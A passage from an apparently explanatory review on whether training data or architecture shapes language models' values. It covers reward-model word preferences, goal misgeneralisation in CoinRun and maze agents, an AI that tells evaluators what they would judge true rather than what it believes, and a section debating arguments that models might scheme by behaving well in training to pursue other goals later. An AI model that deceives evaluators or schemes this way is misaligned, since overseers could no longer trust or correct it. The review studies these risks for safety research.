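where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give it. If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gave it 50%, the score would be 0.3 × log 5, or about 0.48. The first factor keeps the comparison from being swamped by tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger log ratio than "Freedom" in this example, but its score is practically zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model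 with a Llama model, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of the gap. But reward models built on Qwen, which favoured relationship words even more than Gemma did, still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

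Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in how models balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a bad cake and asks for an opinion. Murthy and colleagues used a model's choice among eight possible replies to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, to the listener's feelings, and to the impression the speaker makes. They trained two starting models with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training algorithms, and the starting model had the most lasting influence.

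The two feedback datasets were UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, in which Bhatia and colleagues found little contrast between the stances of preferred and rejected answers. If the contrast in politeness was also small, the comparison understates the effect feedback data could have. Murthy and colleagues also started from models that had already been through some post-training, so the starting model's influence reflects that training as well as pretraining.

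The influence of the starting model could come from data or architecture, as in Itzhak and colleagues' study of cognitive biases. Llama and Gemma, for example, differ in their pretraining corpora, tokenisers and design details.

### Goals that the training data cannot tell apart

The experiments so far show that data can change a model's values. The argument that inductive bias shapes those values starts from cases where several goals would earn the same reward, so the data don't determine which one the model learns.

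The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rewards fitted two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It avoided obstacles as competently as before but pursued the wrong goal, a kind of failure called goal misgeneralisation.

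This training set is also ambiguous, but between two goals rather than between colour and shape, and it leaves the same doubt about whether the architecture is responsible. The agent may have learned to go to the end of the level because that goal was easier to learn. Running right always worked during training, while going to the coin required the agent to recognise it.

A few examples that separate the goals can be enough to prevent the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in CoinRun, it was enough to put the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels. In the paper's own games, a simulated mouse moved through a maze. In one, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. It learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless the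 cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. A second game had a similar threshold, and in a third about 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' explanation does not depend on a strong bias towards the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible score on each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may end with a mouse that always goes to the corner. They say this proves that misgeneralisation is possible, but does not model which goal the network is inclined to learn.

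They also changed the selection of training levels to favour those on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, which made the informative levels more common in training. The strongest version of the method worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it needed the best possible score for every level. Suitable data could therefore override the agent's default towards the wrong goal.

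Sometimes no such examples are available. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions, including some whose answers its developers can't check. An honest AI reports what it believes, while another gives whatever answer a human evaluator would judge true. As long as the evaluators are right about everything they check, both get perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI. They don't prove which of the two is more likely, which would depend on the inductive bias.

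### When a simpler solution wins

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a simpler, unintended solution may win even when the data do favour the intended one. Their argument uses a result from Bayesian statistics. Let the unintended solution have a slightly higher average error, by an amount a, and a lower complexity, by an amount b. Complexity here measures how precisely the weights have to be set. After n training examples, the log odds in favour of the unintended solution are approximately

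b log n − a n

The first term rewards simplicity and the second penalises error. The error term grows faster, so the intended solution eventually becomes more probable, but this can take many examples. With invented values of b = 10 and a = 0.01, the simpler solution remains more probable until about 9,100 examples.

If the two solutions fit the data equally well, *a* is zero and the second term disappears. More data of the same kind then only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. In CoinRun, this would mean that more levels with the coin at the end could not correct the agent's goal.

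It is uncertain how far this applies to real training, because the formula describes Bayesian inference and training by gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex and accurate one, much as the formula predicts. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity is harmful only if the unintended goal is simpler than the intended one, and nobody has measured whether this is the case for a language model's values.

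### Simplicity and counting arguments about scheming

The most worrying version of the problem is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue a different goal later. A schemer could earn the same rewards as a model with the intended goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines several reasons why training might still favour one over the other.

In the counting argument, a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a goal close to what the training rewards, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because many such goals give it a reason to cooperate for now. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training might be expected to produce one. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, in which there are so many ways to be a schemer that the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a reason to rule it out. Carlsmith put the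 probability of scheming at about 25% for models advanced enough to scheme and trained by standard methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. For example, the small network in Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments has seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 input patterns. If training settles the answers for 100 of them, the other 28 can be filled in about 268 million ways, most of which get roughly half of the 28 wrong. Yet such networks do much better than that when the true rule is simple.

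Evidence on simplicity bias supports Belrose and Pope's reply. Random weights produce some functions vastly more often than others, so counting functions, or goals, as if each were equally likely gives the wrong answer. Counting settings of the weights instead could repair the argument. This approach has some support, since randomly sampled weights that fit the data often generalise about as well as trained ones when the training set is large enough. But it requires knowing what share of the weight settings that earn high reward produce a schemer, which no one has estimated. The reply therefore removes the counting argument as evidence for scheming, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

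According to the simplicity argument, a schemer's goal can be simpler than the intended goal, which may be full of exceptions and fine distinctions. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can settle on one that is easy to represent. Carlsmith thought this advantage was probably small, because a capable model already represents human concepts and may need little extra to aim at one of them. A schemer also has to work out when to cooperate, and training may discourage that extra effort.

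Belrose and Pope also question whether a network stores a goal separately from the rest of what it does. If it doesn't, the length of a goal's description may have little to do with how easily a network learns the behaviour. The experiments on simplicity bias instead measure how compressible or smooth a network's outputs are as its inputs change. On that measure, a schemer might be more complex than a non-schemer, because it behaves one way in training and another when an opportunity arises.

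The word "simple" can obscure this gap. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make a similar complaint in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* about theories of why networks generalise. Classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of one particular model, which no theorem connects to generalisation. An argument that schemers are likely because their goals are simple needs its own justification for connecting simplicity to likelihood, and so far it has none.

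Simplicity bias better supports the worry that a model will learn a crude substitute for the intended goal. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple feature even when complex ones were more accurate. Running to the end of the level looks like the same kind of shortcut, and it doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

Both arguments also tend to assume that training starts from nothing. A language model has already learned preferences from its corpus when post-training begins, as Tice and colleagues' models had, and these may help determine which goal it learns when more than one fits the rewards.

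### Agreement between model families

A value shared by models from different companies may come from their training text rather than from something basic about neural networks. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. In all seven, the internal activity distinguished language about each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The paper concludes that this structure emerges from predicting large amounts of ordinary text.

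That is plausible, but the models' agreement can't establish it. They are all transformers trained to predict the next token, and their corpora draw heavily on the same public web, so comparing them hardly changes the relevant evidence. The shared architecture, objective and text would each lead us to expect this agreement. A model can also distinguish talk of loyalty from talk of fairness without favouring either.

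Corpora can overlap in less visible ways too. Liu and colleagues had models with known opinions answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the opinions even though the data contained no opinion questions, and even when the two models came from different families. As more training text comes from other models, two companies' models may agree because both learned from the same third model. A filter that removes only explicit opinions would leave this evidence in the data.

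Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models from the major providers relied on different moral concerns, and that the differences grew with capability. But those models also differ in corpus, design and post-training, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

### The experiment that is missing

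To measure how much architecture contributes to a model's values, researchers would have to train different architectures from scratch on the same text and compare the values of the resulting models. A limited search found no study that does this. Kabir and colleagues came close when they compared transformers with n-gram models trained on the same biased text, but they measured social biases rather than what a model endorses or chooses.

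Tice and colleagues have released their corpora, so someone could train a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, on both the ordinary corpus and the one with added documents about aligned AI. Two architectures, two corpora and three seeds would make 12 runs, or about 240,000 chip-hours if each run takes as much compute as theirs did. All 12 models would then need the same post-training.

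The models would also have to be about equally good at understanding the scenarios. A model that often misreads the options will score close to 50% whatever its values are, and that score could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.
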